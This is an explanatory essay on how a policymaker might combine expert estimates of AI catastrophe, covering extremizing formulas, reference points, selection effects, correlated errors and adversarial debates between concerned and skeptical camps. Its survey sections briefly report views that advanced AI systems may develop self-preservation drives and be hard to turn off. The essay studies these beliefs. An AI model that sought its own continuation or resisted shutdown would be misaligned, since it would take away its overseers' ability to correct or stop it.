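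The rule gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem if a colleague's credence of q is evidence with a likelihood ratio of q/(1 − q). A credence of 50% then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the listener's credence. Easwaran and colleagues call this the break-even point. Credences of 97% and 96% are both above it, so the rule gives a credence higher than either. Credences of 40% and 90% are on opposite sides of it, so the rule gives a credence between them, 86%.

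A third party who starts at the break-even point should therefore adopt a more extreme estimate than either opinion if both fall on the same side of that point and rest on independent evidence, even if the two opinions differ. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) argues that laypeople can sometimes use Upco to resolve disagreements between experts, which is the problem policymakers face.

But she cannot apply the simple version to AI catastrophe. If ten researchers each told her 5%, she would multiply ten odds of 1 to 19 and get a probability of about one in six trillion. Multiplying the odds would count any shared evidence ten times. The rule also treats 5% as evidence against catastrophe because it is below 50%, even though she might have expected a much lower figure for a new technology.

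### The reference point decides the direction

Easwaran and colleagues allow for break-even points other than 50%. In one of their examples, friends in Southern California are planning a day at the beach, and all of them know that it is sunny there 80% of the time. A friend who puts the chance of sun at 80% adds no new information. A friend who says 70% has probably seen a discouraging forecast, even though 70% is above 50%.

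*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) accordingly describes extremizing as, more precisely, a move directly away from a prior probability. If L₀ is the log-odds of that prior, the formula becomes

L* = L₀ + d × (L − L₀)

With a prior of 50%, L₀ is zero and this is the same as the earlier formula. But suppose the two doctors had started from 10%, because the infection is rare, and still ended at 70%. Each test must then have been strong evidence for the infection, and the two together justify 98%. If the doctors had started from 90% and ended at 70%, each test must have been evidence against the infection, and the two tests together justify only 38%.

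The choice matters even more for the two camps. The table starts from their logarithmic pool of 1.7% and their linear pool of 10.1%. If the camps have the same prior and completely independent evidence, the correct adjustment is to apply a factor of 2 to the logarithmic pool.

| Reference point | Logarithmic pool, factor 1.5 | Logarithmic pool, factor 2 | Linear pool, factor 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
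| 50% | 0.23% | 0.03% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 14% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 6.7% | 23% | 54% |

The factor of 2 produces synergy in two rows. With a reference point of 50%, both camps' figures count as evidence against catastrophe, and the result is lower than the skeptical camp's 0.12%. With a reference point of 0.1%, both figures count as evidence for catastrophe, and the result is higher than the concerned camp's 20%. With a reference point of 5%, the two figures fall on opposite sides of it, and the result lies between them.

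If a policymaker borrowed an extremizing factor of 2.5 from geopolitical forecasting and used 50% as the reference point, the logarithmic pool would fall to about 0.004% and the linear pool to about 0.4%. If the logarithmic pool was already correct, adjusting it this way would understate the risk more than 400-fold.

A reference point of 50% did less harm in the contests because of how the organizers chose the questions. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a large forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the tournament's questions mostly concerned events between a month and a year away, and that the organizers chose them so that a reasonable answer would be between 10% and 90%. AI catastrophe doesn't fit that time frame or that range of probabilities.

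There is also no obvious alternative to 50%. One suggested baseline is the answers of well-calibrated people who know little about the subject, but the public's answers about human extinction depend too heavily on the question's wording to serve as one. Another is an earlier forecast on the same question, but this only works if the experts started from that forecast and have learned something since.

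The table also implies, oddly, that the more improbable someone initially thinks AI catastrophe is, the more the experts' pooled figure should alarm them. This makes sense if the experts began with the same low prior, since only strong evidence could have taken them from 0.1% to 1.7%. But if the concerned camp began with a much higher prior, its 20% may reflect that prior and very little evidence. The two camps may well have different priors, in which case no single reference point is right for both.

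### How far to extremize without knowing the overlap

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, ask how someone should combine forecasts without knowing how far the experts' evidence overlaps. They begin with a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. An expert who sees one toss land heads should estimate that chance at 2/3. If two experts see different tosses and both report 2/3, the coin has landed heads twice, and the best estimate is 3/4. The experts' average is 1/6 above the prior of 1/2 and the best estimate is 1/4 above it, so the average's distance from the prior should be multiplied by 1.5.

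To find a factor that works more generally, Neyman and Roughgarden imagine an opponent who knows the chosen rule and arranges the experts' evidence to make it perform as badly as possible. The main constraint on the opponent is, roughly, that each further piece of evidence must add less the more the experts already know. They score a rule by how much it reduces squared error compared with reporting the prior, as a share of the reduction that someone with all the experts' evidence could achieve.

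With two experts, a simple average guarantees about 71% of the possible improvement, and no rule that ignores the prior can guarantee more. Multiplying the average's distance from the prior by 1.29 guarantees 76%, the most any rule can guarantee when the prior is known. Neyman and Roughgarden's factor grows with the number of experts but never exceeds √3 (about 1.73). It stays this low because the experts might all know the same things, in which case any extremizing would make the estimate worse.

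The condition about further evidence excludes cases like Carol and Dan's coins, where each toss is uninformative alone but the two together determine the answer. Extremizing their two reports of 50% cannot produce the right answer. So experts must have different evidence, and each expert's evidence must be informative by itself.

Neyman and Roughgarden's result applies to averages of ordinary quantities such as economic growth. It does not automatically carry over to log-odds, although the Metaculus test used their factor that way. If the policymaker applies the result directly to probabilities, with two experts and a prior of 5%, the linear pool rises only from 10.1% to 11.5%. With a prior of 50%, the same formula gives −1.6%, which is not a probability. The result also assumes that the experts share a prior and draw the correct conclusions from their evidence. The two camps disagree so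 widely that at least one of these assumptions is probably false.

### Do the camps know different things?

The best argument for making the camps' pooled estimate more extreme is that no expert has seen all the relevant evidence. Some know how AI companies train their systems, and others know how institutions respond to danger or how often long-range predictions fail. The wide gap between the camps might be a sign that they know different things.

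But people can also disagree widely when they have the same evidence. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study had months to share any private evidence they started with, and most of the evidence about AI takeover is published arguments and experiments.

Extremizing after such an exchange can count evidence twice. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, one person has a credence of 80% and meets two others who independently reached 60%. Multiplying their odds gives a credence of 90%. But if the other two have already shared their credences and both moved to 69%, multiplying the odds in the same way gives 95%, although there is no new evidence. Easwaran and colleagues correct this by giving each of the two a weight of one half, which returns the result to 90%.

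Experts who share their evidence can still reinforce each other a little, because they may interpret it independently. Easwaran and colleagues describe two meteorologists who study the same data. Each is 75% sure that the data support a 60% chance of rain and otherwise thinks they support 40%, so both forecast 55%. After learning that they agree, each can be 90% sure of their interpretation, which raises the forecast to 58%. Multiplying their odds of rain would give 60%, and adding more meteorologists would push the result higher, but agreement about these data cannot justify a forecast above 60%. Similarly, a policymaker who finds many skeptics at 0.12% can become surer that the published arguments support a low figure, but she should not multiply their odds until the estimate is close to zero. This kind of reinforcement also requires experts to agree, and the two camps disagree.

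### No record to fit

Even if the camps had some private evidence, the policymaker would not know how much more extreme to make the pooled estimate. Satopää and colleagues could work out a factor by comparing forecasts with 69 outcomes. AI catastrophe has never occurred, and if it did, it would be too late to use the result.

Waiting for more data would not solve this. Suppose researchers collected forecasts of AI catastrophe every year and scored them at year's end. Every scored outcome would be "no", because nobody would survive a catastrophe to score the forecasts. If all the forecasts were below 50%, moving them further from 50% would always improve the score, so the best-fitting factor would be infinite. This would happen even if the risk were substantial. At a risk of 1% a year, for example, there is an 82% chance of going 20 years without a catastrophe.

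She could fit a factor on other questions about AI, such as whether a system will pass a certain test by a certain date. That factor might be useful for similar forecasts. But the right factor depends on how much private evidence the forecasters had and how cautious they were, and both may differ for AI takeover.

Without a known reference point, a track record or much reason to expect private evidence, the policymaker should set the factor to 1, which leaves the pooled estimate unchanged. With a factor of 1.5, a pooled estimate of 1.7% could become either 0.23% or 6.7% depending on the reference point, so an error in the reference point would matter more than a small error in the factor.

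### Pulling the estimate back

The formula also works with a factor below 1, which pulls the estimate toward the prior, and a factor of zero gives the prior. With a prior of 5% and a factor of one half, the logarithmic pool rises from 1.7% to 2.9% and the linear pool falls from 10.1% to 7.1%. The linear estimate is then about 2.4 times the logarithmic one, compared with about 6 times before.

Making a pooled estimate less extreme is reasonable if the experts are overconfident, meaning that they have moved further from a sensible starting point than their evidence justifies. Forecasters on Metaculus can correct their overconfidence because they learn within months or years whether they were right, but people who estimate the chance of catastrophe by 2100 get no such feedback. Pooling also would not remove a mistake that a whole camp shares.

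There are two objections to pulling the experts' estimates back toward a policymaker's prior. First, experts may already have moved their figures toward a cautious starting point to allow for what they do not know, which is one of Baron and colleagues' reasons for extremizing. Pulling their estimates back again would then count the same caution twice. Second, the policymaker's prior may already reflect the experts' opinions, in which case moving toward it just gives those opinions more weight.

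For someone with a prior she can defend, it is still safer to err by pulling the pooled estimate toward that prior than by extremizing it. A factor between 0 and 1 keeps her estimate between the prior and the experts' pooled figure, whereas extremizing can take it beyond every opinion she has heard. How far she pulls depends on her judgment of how reliable the experts are, which she should state openly because no data can supply it.

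### Where private evidence remains

A policymaker should take synergy seriously in one situation, which arises because AI companies can test their own systems without publishing the results. Suppose safety teams at two companies both start with a 5% credence in AI catastrophe, and each raises it to 15% after confidential tests. If the tests are independent evidence, Upco with a break-even point of 5% gives 37%, while averaging gives 15%.

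The true answer would probably lie between these figures, because the companies build similar systems and might make similar mistakes in testing them. She could not work out where it lies from the two teams' credences alone. She would need to see the tests, or have someone she trusts compare them, and then she would not have to guess a factor.

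## Who becomes an expert, and how independent their opinions are

The methods for combining opinions take the experts as given, but people do not become experts on AI at random. Someone who concludes that AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to work on AI safety, while someone who finds the arguments weak will usually work on something else. The result is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when who joins a group depends on something related to their opinions.

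### How one in ten becomes four in five

Suppose 1,000 people examine the arguments for AI catastrophe and 100 are convinced. Of those 100, 80% go into AI safety. Only 2% of the other 900 do, perhaps because they enjoy the technical problems. The profession then has 80 members who believe in the danger and 18 who don't, so about 82% of its members are convinced, compared with 10% of everyone who examined the arguments.

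In this example, convinced people are 40 times as likely to join, so selection raises the odds that a person is convinced from 1:9 among those who looked to 40:9 among those who joined. The table shows the effect of the same entry rates when the arguments are more or less convincing.

| Convinced, of all who looked | Size of the profession | Convinced, within the profession |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 68% |
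| 10% | 98 | 82% |
| 20% | 176 | 91% |

Suppose the arguments would convince 20% of the people who read them if the danger is real and 5% if it isn't. Most AI safety researchers would be worried in both cases, because the people who are convinced are the ones most likely to enter the field. A policymaker who learns only that most of these researchers are worried has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the danger is real. The share of all readers who were convinced would tell her much more, but hardly anyone surveys the readers who weren't.

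If a policymaker knew the entry rates, she could undo the selection by dividing the odds that an expert is convinced by 40. Without those rates, she can't tell how much of the original population was convinced. A profession that is 82% convinced could also come from a population that is 31% convinced, if selection multiplies the odds by 10, or 4% convinced, if it multiplies them by 100.

Several weak filters can skew a group's opinions as much as one strong filter. Suppose people convinced of the risk of AI takeover are twice as likely as others to pass each of five stages, such as applying for a fellowship, getting a job, staying in it, going to a conference and answering a survey there. Together the stages multiply the odds that a person is convinced by 32, so a group that starts out 10% convinced ends up 78% convinced.

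### Developers and superforecasters

The filter works in the opposite direction for people who build AI. If 5% of the 100 convinced people and 40% of the other 900 become developers, only 5 of the 365 developers, or 1.4%, believe in the danger. The same 1,000 people have then produced a mostly alarmed profession and an almost entirely unworried one. The real filter must be weaker, since some very worried people, including Hubinger, work at AI companies. But Kestin and Soares (2026) suggest in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that career selection may have lowered the AI researchers' estimates in the 2023 survey.

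The size of the minority in each profession is more informative than the majority view. If the arguments convinced 20% of people instead of 10%, the worried share of developers would roughly double, from 1.4% to 3.0%, and the unworried share of safety researchers would halve, from 18% to 9%. A policymaker tracking whether the evidence is becoming more worrying could therefore watch for a growing share of worried developers. She would have to rule out other causes, such as companies hiring more worried people.

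Superforecasters may not be neutral judges of AI risk, even though they did not enter forecasting because of their opinions about AI. They earned the title by being accurate on short-range questions, where it usually works best to start from the base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Suppose that half of 1,000 forecasters rely mainly on base rates and the other half mainly on arguments about how new things will work. If 10% of the base-rate forecasters and 2% of the others do well enough to qualify, 50 of the 60 superforecasters will rely mainly on base rates. People who reason this way will give human extinction a low probability whether or not it is coming, because it has no precedent.

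When superforecasters agree on a low figure, part of the reason may be that forecasting contests rewarded one way of thinking, though that way of thinking may still be the right one for AI. Superforecasters on LEAP's panel gave a higher chance than the experts did to a smaller disaster with many precedents, so they are not simply optimists.

### Money, status and people who leave

Salaries and reputations can also keep people's opinions in line with their jobs. A developer who decides that AI is too dangerous to build may have to give up a career, and so may a safety researcher who decides that it is harmless.

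A University College London (UCL) survey of AI researchers provides a rough test of whether company money explains developers' calm. About the same share of researchers in industry and in universities named existential risk as their greatest worry, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation. If money explained the calm, industry researchers should have named it less often. O'Donovan and colleagues report that industry researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI, so employers may influence opinions slightly. This comparison doesn't test the influence of status, because academics want it too.

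People who change their minds often leave their profession, which can hide what its members have learned. If a tenth of the 80 convinced researchers among the 98 in the example came to think the danger is small, there would be 26 doubters. If half of those doubters then left, 72 of the remaining 85 researchers would be convinced. The convinced share would have risen from 82% to 85%, even though eight researchers had found reasons to be less worried. The effect is reversed among developers, where the remaining staff are on average a little less worried after a worried employee resigns, as Coxon did.

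### Why philosophers of religion believe in God

Philosophy of religion offers a close parallel. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) compares three earlier surveys, in which 60% to 73% of specialists in the subject believed in God, while 12% to 24% of other philosophers did.

The blog What's Wrong with the World (2009) offered two explanations for such figures. Atheists can say that people who already believed in God for nonphilosophical reasons entered the field in large numbers. Theists can say that the specialists have studied the arguments for God in most depth and so understand them best. Similarly, the concerned camp can say that AI safety researchers are worried because they know the arguments, while the skeptical camp can say that worry led these researchers to study the arguments in the first place.

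In *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, published in Reflections on What Matters, a theist accepts that the selection explanation is partly right but argues that it counts against atheists too. If selection shapes specialists' opinions, the opinions of philosophers at large may not reflect the strength of the arguments either. This second claim needs separate evidence that another filter keeps believers out of philosophy as a whole. Only 47 of 931 respondents in one of the surveys were specialists, so selection into that group barely affects the overall figure.

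De Cruz's own survey comes closer to an answer, because she asked 139 philosophers of religion about their past. About 44% said a religious upbringing or identity had helped draw them to the subject, 33% mentioned philosophical interest, and only 7% mentioned a wish to defend or spread their views. Seventeen respondents said they had gone from belief to nonbelief, often as undergraduates, and 13 had gone the other way.

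Studying philosophy evidently changed some minds, but the changes in the two directions nearly cancel out, so they cannot explain why theists are three to six times as common among philosophers of religion as among other philosophers. Most of that gap probably comes from who chose the field. Most respondents had started as believers, which left more believers than nonbelievers to convert, so the numbers don't show that the arguments favor atheism. The numbers also leave out anyone who lost their faith and then left the field. De Cruz warns that philosophers like to see themselves as guided by reason and may play down other influences.

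Philosophers in general seem to rarely change their minds. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, compared the answers that the same people gave in 2009 and 2020, and found that support for most positions changed by less than two percentage points. These are net changes, so they could hide people who moved in opposite directions. Bourget and Chalmers also found that when a department's views had shifted differently from those of individuals, much of the difference was due to younger philosophers who had not taken the earlier survey, which suggests that a discipline's opinion can change because its membership changes.

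Belief may even affect how people regard their opponents. De Cruz, in *Religious disagreement*, found that philosophers' religious beliefs influence how they assess religious disagreement. If the same is true of AI, each camp's view on AI takeover partly influences which opponents it thinks deserve a hearing.

### Familiarity with the arguments

Several studies have examined how knowledge of AI safety relates to concern about AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. The less familiar people were with the term, the more they tended to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (a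 correlation of −0.23 between familiarity and agreement). Among those who knew little about "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans, 41% thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew it well.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. But people who are already worried have more reason to read that research, which would produce the same correlation. The terms also come from the concerned camp's own literature. The most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning, so a skeptic could just as fairly conclude that concern comes from ignorance of how AI works. And a correlation of −0.23 is weak, since familiarity would account for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

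The sample also has selection effects. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and most of the safety researchers who responded came from the fellowship program that funded the study.

Field's study also includes a better test. Participants were randomly assigned to read one of four short texts, so differences between the groups could not come from selection. Three texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Field found no clear effect on anyone's opinions. This is weak evidence against the idea that skeptics only need to hear the arguments, because the texts took only a few minutes to read and only 87 people, about 22 per text, got far enough to answer the questions that followed.

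### Before and after a public event

In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. Kestin, a physicist there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues. The audience asked questions at the end. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

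Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people. Among these people, the median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
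| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The same people answered both times, so the rise is not due to who attended. An hour of argument can change newcomers' minds, at least for an evening, but this doesn't show that they learned something true. Newcomers may have changed their minds most because the arguments were good and new to them, or because they did not yet know the best replies. They may also have felt some social pressure, even though the survey was anonymous. Testing these explanations would require having a similar audience hear a skeptic, then surveying both audiences again some months later.

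The audience's starting estimates were high mostly because of who chose to attend. People who come to a March evening event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical, and their mean estimate was 34 points higher than that of the researchers in the 2023 survey. Some of that gap comes from the added assumption about unimpeded companies and from two more years of AI progress. But even if selection explains only half of the gap, it made nearly three times as much difference as anything Soares or Kestin said.

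Before the event, people who knew more about the arguments were not significantly more worried than people who knew less. This seems to contradict Field, but it may be another selection effect, because the newcomers who chose to attend may have been unusually worried for newcomers.

### Leaders in AI safety

In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question covered every cause, not only AI. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%.

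That median is five times the figure for AI researchers in 2023. The leaders may know more about the subject, but people who think the risk is small also seldom become leaders in reducing it, and the survey can't separate these explanations. The leaders' median date for the arrival of powerful AI was 2033, but that doesn't settle the timing either, because people who expect it much later have less reason to make AI safety their career.

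One critic complained that the organizers had chosen guests partly for their shared outlook and had recommended memos for them to read in advance. An organizer agreed there was some selection but thought many guests had answered before reading the memos.

The most informative result is that estimates of the probability of catastrophe ranged from 5% to 95%. The respondents had all been selected in much the same way and had probably read much of the same literature, so knowing the arguments well evidently does not lead everyone to the same estimate.

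### Who answers, and what the question suggests

Surveys introduce further selection because some experts do not reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among about 20,000 researchers invited to the 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that "many of the questions are asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions required respondents to assume that a machine will eventually be able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part and later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

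The survey question that produced the 5% median does not contain the assumption Dietterich describes. But asking about extinction still brings it to mind, and people who dislike such questions may stop answering. If most of them are skeptics, the published figures are too high.

About 14% of the invited researchers responded to the survey, and half of those respondents put the risk at 5% or more. The share among all invited researchers could be anywhere from about 7%, if no non-respondent would have given such an estimate, to about 93%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but even a modest difference in response rates can skew the results. For example, if a fifth of researchers are seriously worried and they are twice as likely as others to reply, they will make up a third of the replies.

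Critics also noted that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has received money from organizations that regard AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Katja Grace, its lead researcher, replied that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think, and that she has written at length against the case for extinction risk from AI. She thinks at least one survey should ask researchers about the danger directly.

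O'Donovan and colleagues avoided Dietterich's problem by asking an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had recently published papers, and 3,718 answered the question. One researcher drew up an initial list of categories from a first pass through a tenth of the replies, and at least two team members discussed the categories. Only 3.4% of respondents named existential risk, and another 4.0% named alignment or control. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%.

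This wording is also biased, because asking for a single worry leaves out dangers that people consider terrible but unlikely. The response rate, 7.6%, was also lower than in the 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues think that probability estimates hide the uncertainty and diversity among researchers, and they present their results as support for treating AI as a normal technology. So in each survey, the choice of question happened to suit the outlook of the people who ran it.

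About half of the survey's respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Of these, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were also more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. One possible source of the disagreement among experts, then, is that a belief in very powerful AI draws some people toward safety research and others toward building it. Researchers who doubt that AI will become very powerful would then be underrepresented in both groups. The survey can't confirm this, because it recorded only respondents' current beliefs, not those they held when they chose their careers.

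### A thousand experts who count as three

Selection makes a group's average estimate too high or too low. When experts share errors, a large group of them may provide little more information than a small one.

Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity. Each expert's error has variance σ², a measure of how far the estimates typically stray from the truth, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

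(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors were independent, the average of m experts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts who would be as informative as the actual group, known as the effective number:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 experts and a correlation of 0.3, this is 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3.

| Correlation of errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts |
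|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Adding experts never raises their effective number above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their opinions. If the correlation is 0.3, ten experts count as 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand count as only 3.3. A policymaker would do better to look for people who think differently than to consult more experts. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.05 count as 6.9, about twice as many as the thousand.

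The same correction for correlation applies when a policymaker treats expert opinions as evidence. Suppose that one expert's alarm would double the odds she gives to catastrophe. A thousand alarmed experts would make her practically certain of it if their opinions were independent. In the simplest statistical model, a thousand experts whose opinions have a correlation of 0.3 count as about 3.3 independent experts, so they multiply her odds by 2 to the power of 3.3, or about ten.

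The correlation in the formula is between the experts' errors, not their opinions, because experts may agree when they are all correct. Nobody can yet measure how far their errors about AI catastrophe correlate, so a policymaker can only look for likely causes of correlation, such as shared teachers, employers and reading. People at the leaders' meeting had several of these in common, and academics who have never read the safety literature may make the same mistakes as a result.

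Even uncorrelated opinions would not make a selected group of experts representative. If only worried people answer a survey, surveying more of them gives a more precise estimate of what worried people think.

### What 241 language models agree on

The 241 language models that Kauk questioned are an extreme case. Most gave answers close to 10%, and 88% of their answers at default settings gave loss of control over AI as the main cause. If 241 human experts had agreed this closely after working separately, a policymaker would have reason to take notice.

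But developers train these models on much of the same text, and Kauk thinks their answers probably echo the published expert polls in that text. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the 241 models together count as 1.1 independent opinions. Adding them to a survey of humans would mostly mean counting the earlier polls again.

The newer models' answers varied even less. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 5.5 percentage points for models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 for later ones. Kauk suggests that the newer models may share more training data, including published estimates. Another possible explanation is that they have better information about their own abilities. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher answers, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Researchers could test the two explanations by training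 a model without any published estimates and asking it the same question.

Human experts could be split into two camps, each copying its own number, even though they disagree too widely to all be copying the same one. If each camp has 500 members whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, and there is no correlation between the camps, the 1,000 experts count as about two and a half independent experts.

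### How to discount a camp

When a policymaker learns that selection explains much of a camp's unanimity, she should move the likelihood ratio she gives its opinion closer to 1. Suppose her credence in AI takeover is 5% and she would have given the concerned camp's alarm a likelihood ratio of 4, which would raise her credence to 17%. If she thinks most of the alarm would exist even if AI were safe, she might lower the ratio to 1.3, which would raise her credence to only 6.4%. Discounting the camp gives her no reason to go below 5%, because a biased sample of worried people is not evidence of safety.

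She should discount the skeptical camp's views in the same way. A likelihood ratio of 1/4 for that camp's lack of concern would have lowered her probability of takeover from 5% to 1.3%, but a ratio of 1/1.3 lowers it only to 3.9%. The independence principle allows both discounts, but she may not use selection to dismiss one camp and then take the other's headcount at face value.

Some experts' opinions deserve a smaller discount for selection than those of their camp as a whole. Selection does not easily explain why a developer became worried after years of building AI, or why a safety researcher became less worried but stayed in the field. A policymaker could ask experts in both camps what De Cruz asked philosophers: what they believed before they entered the subject, and what has changed since. Their memories may be unreliable, but she would learn more from their answers than from another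 list of probabilities.

She could also try to measure the selection model's starting share, which is the proportion of people who find the arguments convincing after examining them. A government could choose, say, 100 engineers, economists and judges at random, pay them well enough that nearly all accept, and have them study material from both camps for several weeks. It would record their estimates before and after, and follow up with anyone who dropped out. The participants would be novices and might still be wrong, but their opinions about AI would not have determined who took part.

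### Good arguments from a biased sample

An argument is no worse when the people making it already believed its conclusion. Most mathematicians who spend years trying to prove a conjecture think it is true, so a poll of them would be poor evidence for it. But if one of them finds a proof, other mathematicians can check it without considering why anyone looked for it.

The people most motivated to study a danger are likely to know its details, including the weak points in the argument that it is real. Grace, who runs surveys that critics call alarmist, has also written one of the longer lists of objections to the idea that AI will cause extinction. One of De Cruz's respondents became an atheist after reading the philosopher David Hume's criticisms of religion at university and then made a career of studying belief.

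Arguments about AI are harder to check than proofs, and a policymaker may be unable to check them herself. But she can split an argument into its premises and ask people outside the camp about each one. Field's survey shows how this might work. The safety researchers strongly rejected the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, while academics averaged 3.3 and industry researchers 3.6. The three groups' answers were much closer on whether sufficiently advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, with averages of 3.7, 3.4 and 3.4. Of all participants, 51% agreed that they will, although most were unfamiliar with the theory that predicts such drives.

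These averages are rough because the sample included only about ten safety researchers. Still, they suggest that one premise of the concerned camp's argument has support well beyond the people the argument drew into the profession. The groups differed much more on whether people could always turn off a misbehaving AI system, with safety researchers averaging 1.3 and academics 2.9. That question is narrower than whether AI will kill everyone, and engineers in neither camp could help answer it.

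## Structured debate between the two camps

Some of the disagreement between the camps might disappear if their members debated each other. Researchers have arranged such debates twice, in a large forecasting tournament in 2022 and in a smaller, more intensive project in 2023.

The 2023 project was an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which opponents agree in advance on questions or tests that could change their views. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for studying superforecasters, has applied the idea to forecasting. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the usual rules. Each side must show it can state the other's position fairly, and the two sides then agree on what data would move either of them toward the other. A neutral umpire often enforces these rules. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability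 Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) proposes that rival schools of thought also stake their reputations on divisive questions, with scorecards that give them a reason to honor the bets.

Even scientists who can test their theories by experiment seldom convert each other this way. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed participants in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". Some in this last group had learned when their own theory holds and when their opponent's does.

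### The 2022 tournament

Ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants and ran in four stages from June to October 2022. It rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy, so participants had good reason to share their best arguments. The AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 12% for a catastrophe that kills roughly 800 million people or more. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38% and 2.13%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite having four months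 to discuss these questions.

Some critics blamed the format. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. One participant had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another thought the teams' discussions had dwindled.

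### Eight weeks of argument

The 2023 project addressed these complaints by focusing on AI and involving fewer people. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven people for each side. The skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group had AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. The organizers expected this group to put the risk above 10%.

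The participants debated on an online forum for eight weeks in April and May. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarize the other's view and look for cruxes. The skeptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

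They were forecasting a narrower outcome than AI catastrophe in the sense used so far. It covered human extinction, or a collapse that would keep either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive and working would not count.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
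|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% in log-odds. It isn't clear that the skeptics became more worried, since their median rose while their mean fell. The most worried skeptic was at 2%, close to the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4%.

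Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but little of the change came from the debate. Three of the six cited the response of governments and the public to AI. That response was growing quickly that spring, after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, which accounts for more than half of the fall in the group's mean. A fourth participant moved some probability from extinction to AI takeover, and so may not have become less worried about AI catastrophe. A fifth had a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose, which sounds like the result of an argument. The sixth gave no reason.

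### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues consider four explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement between the groups, different expectations about the years up to 2030, different expectations about the longer term, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

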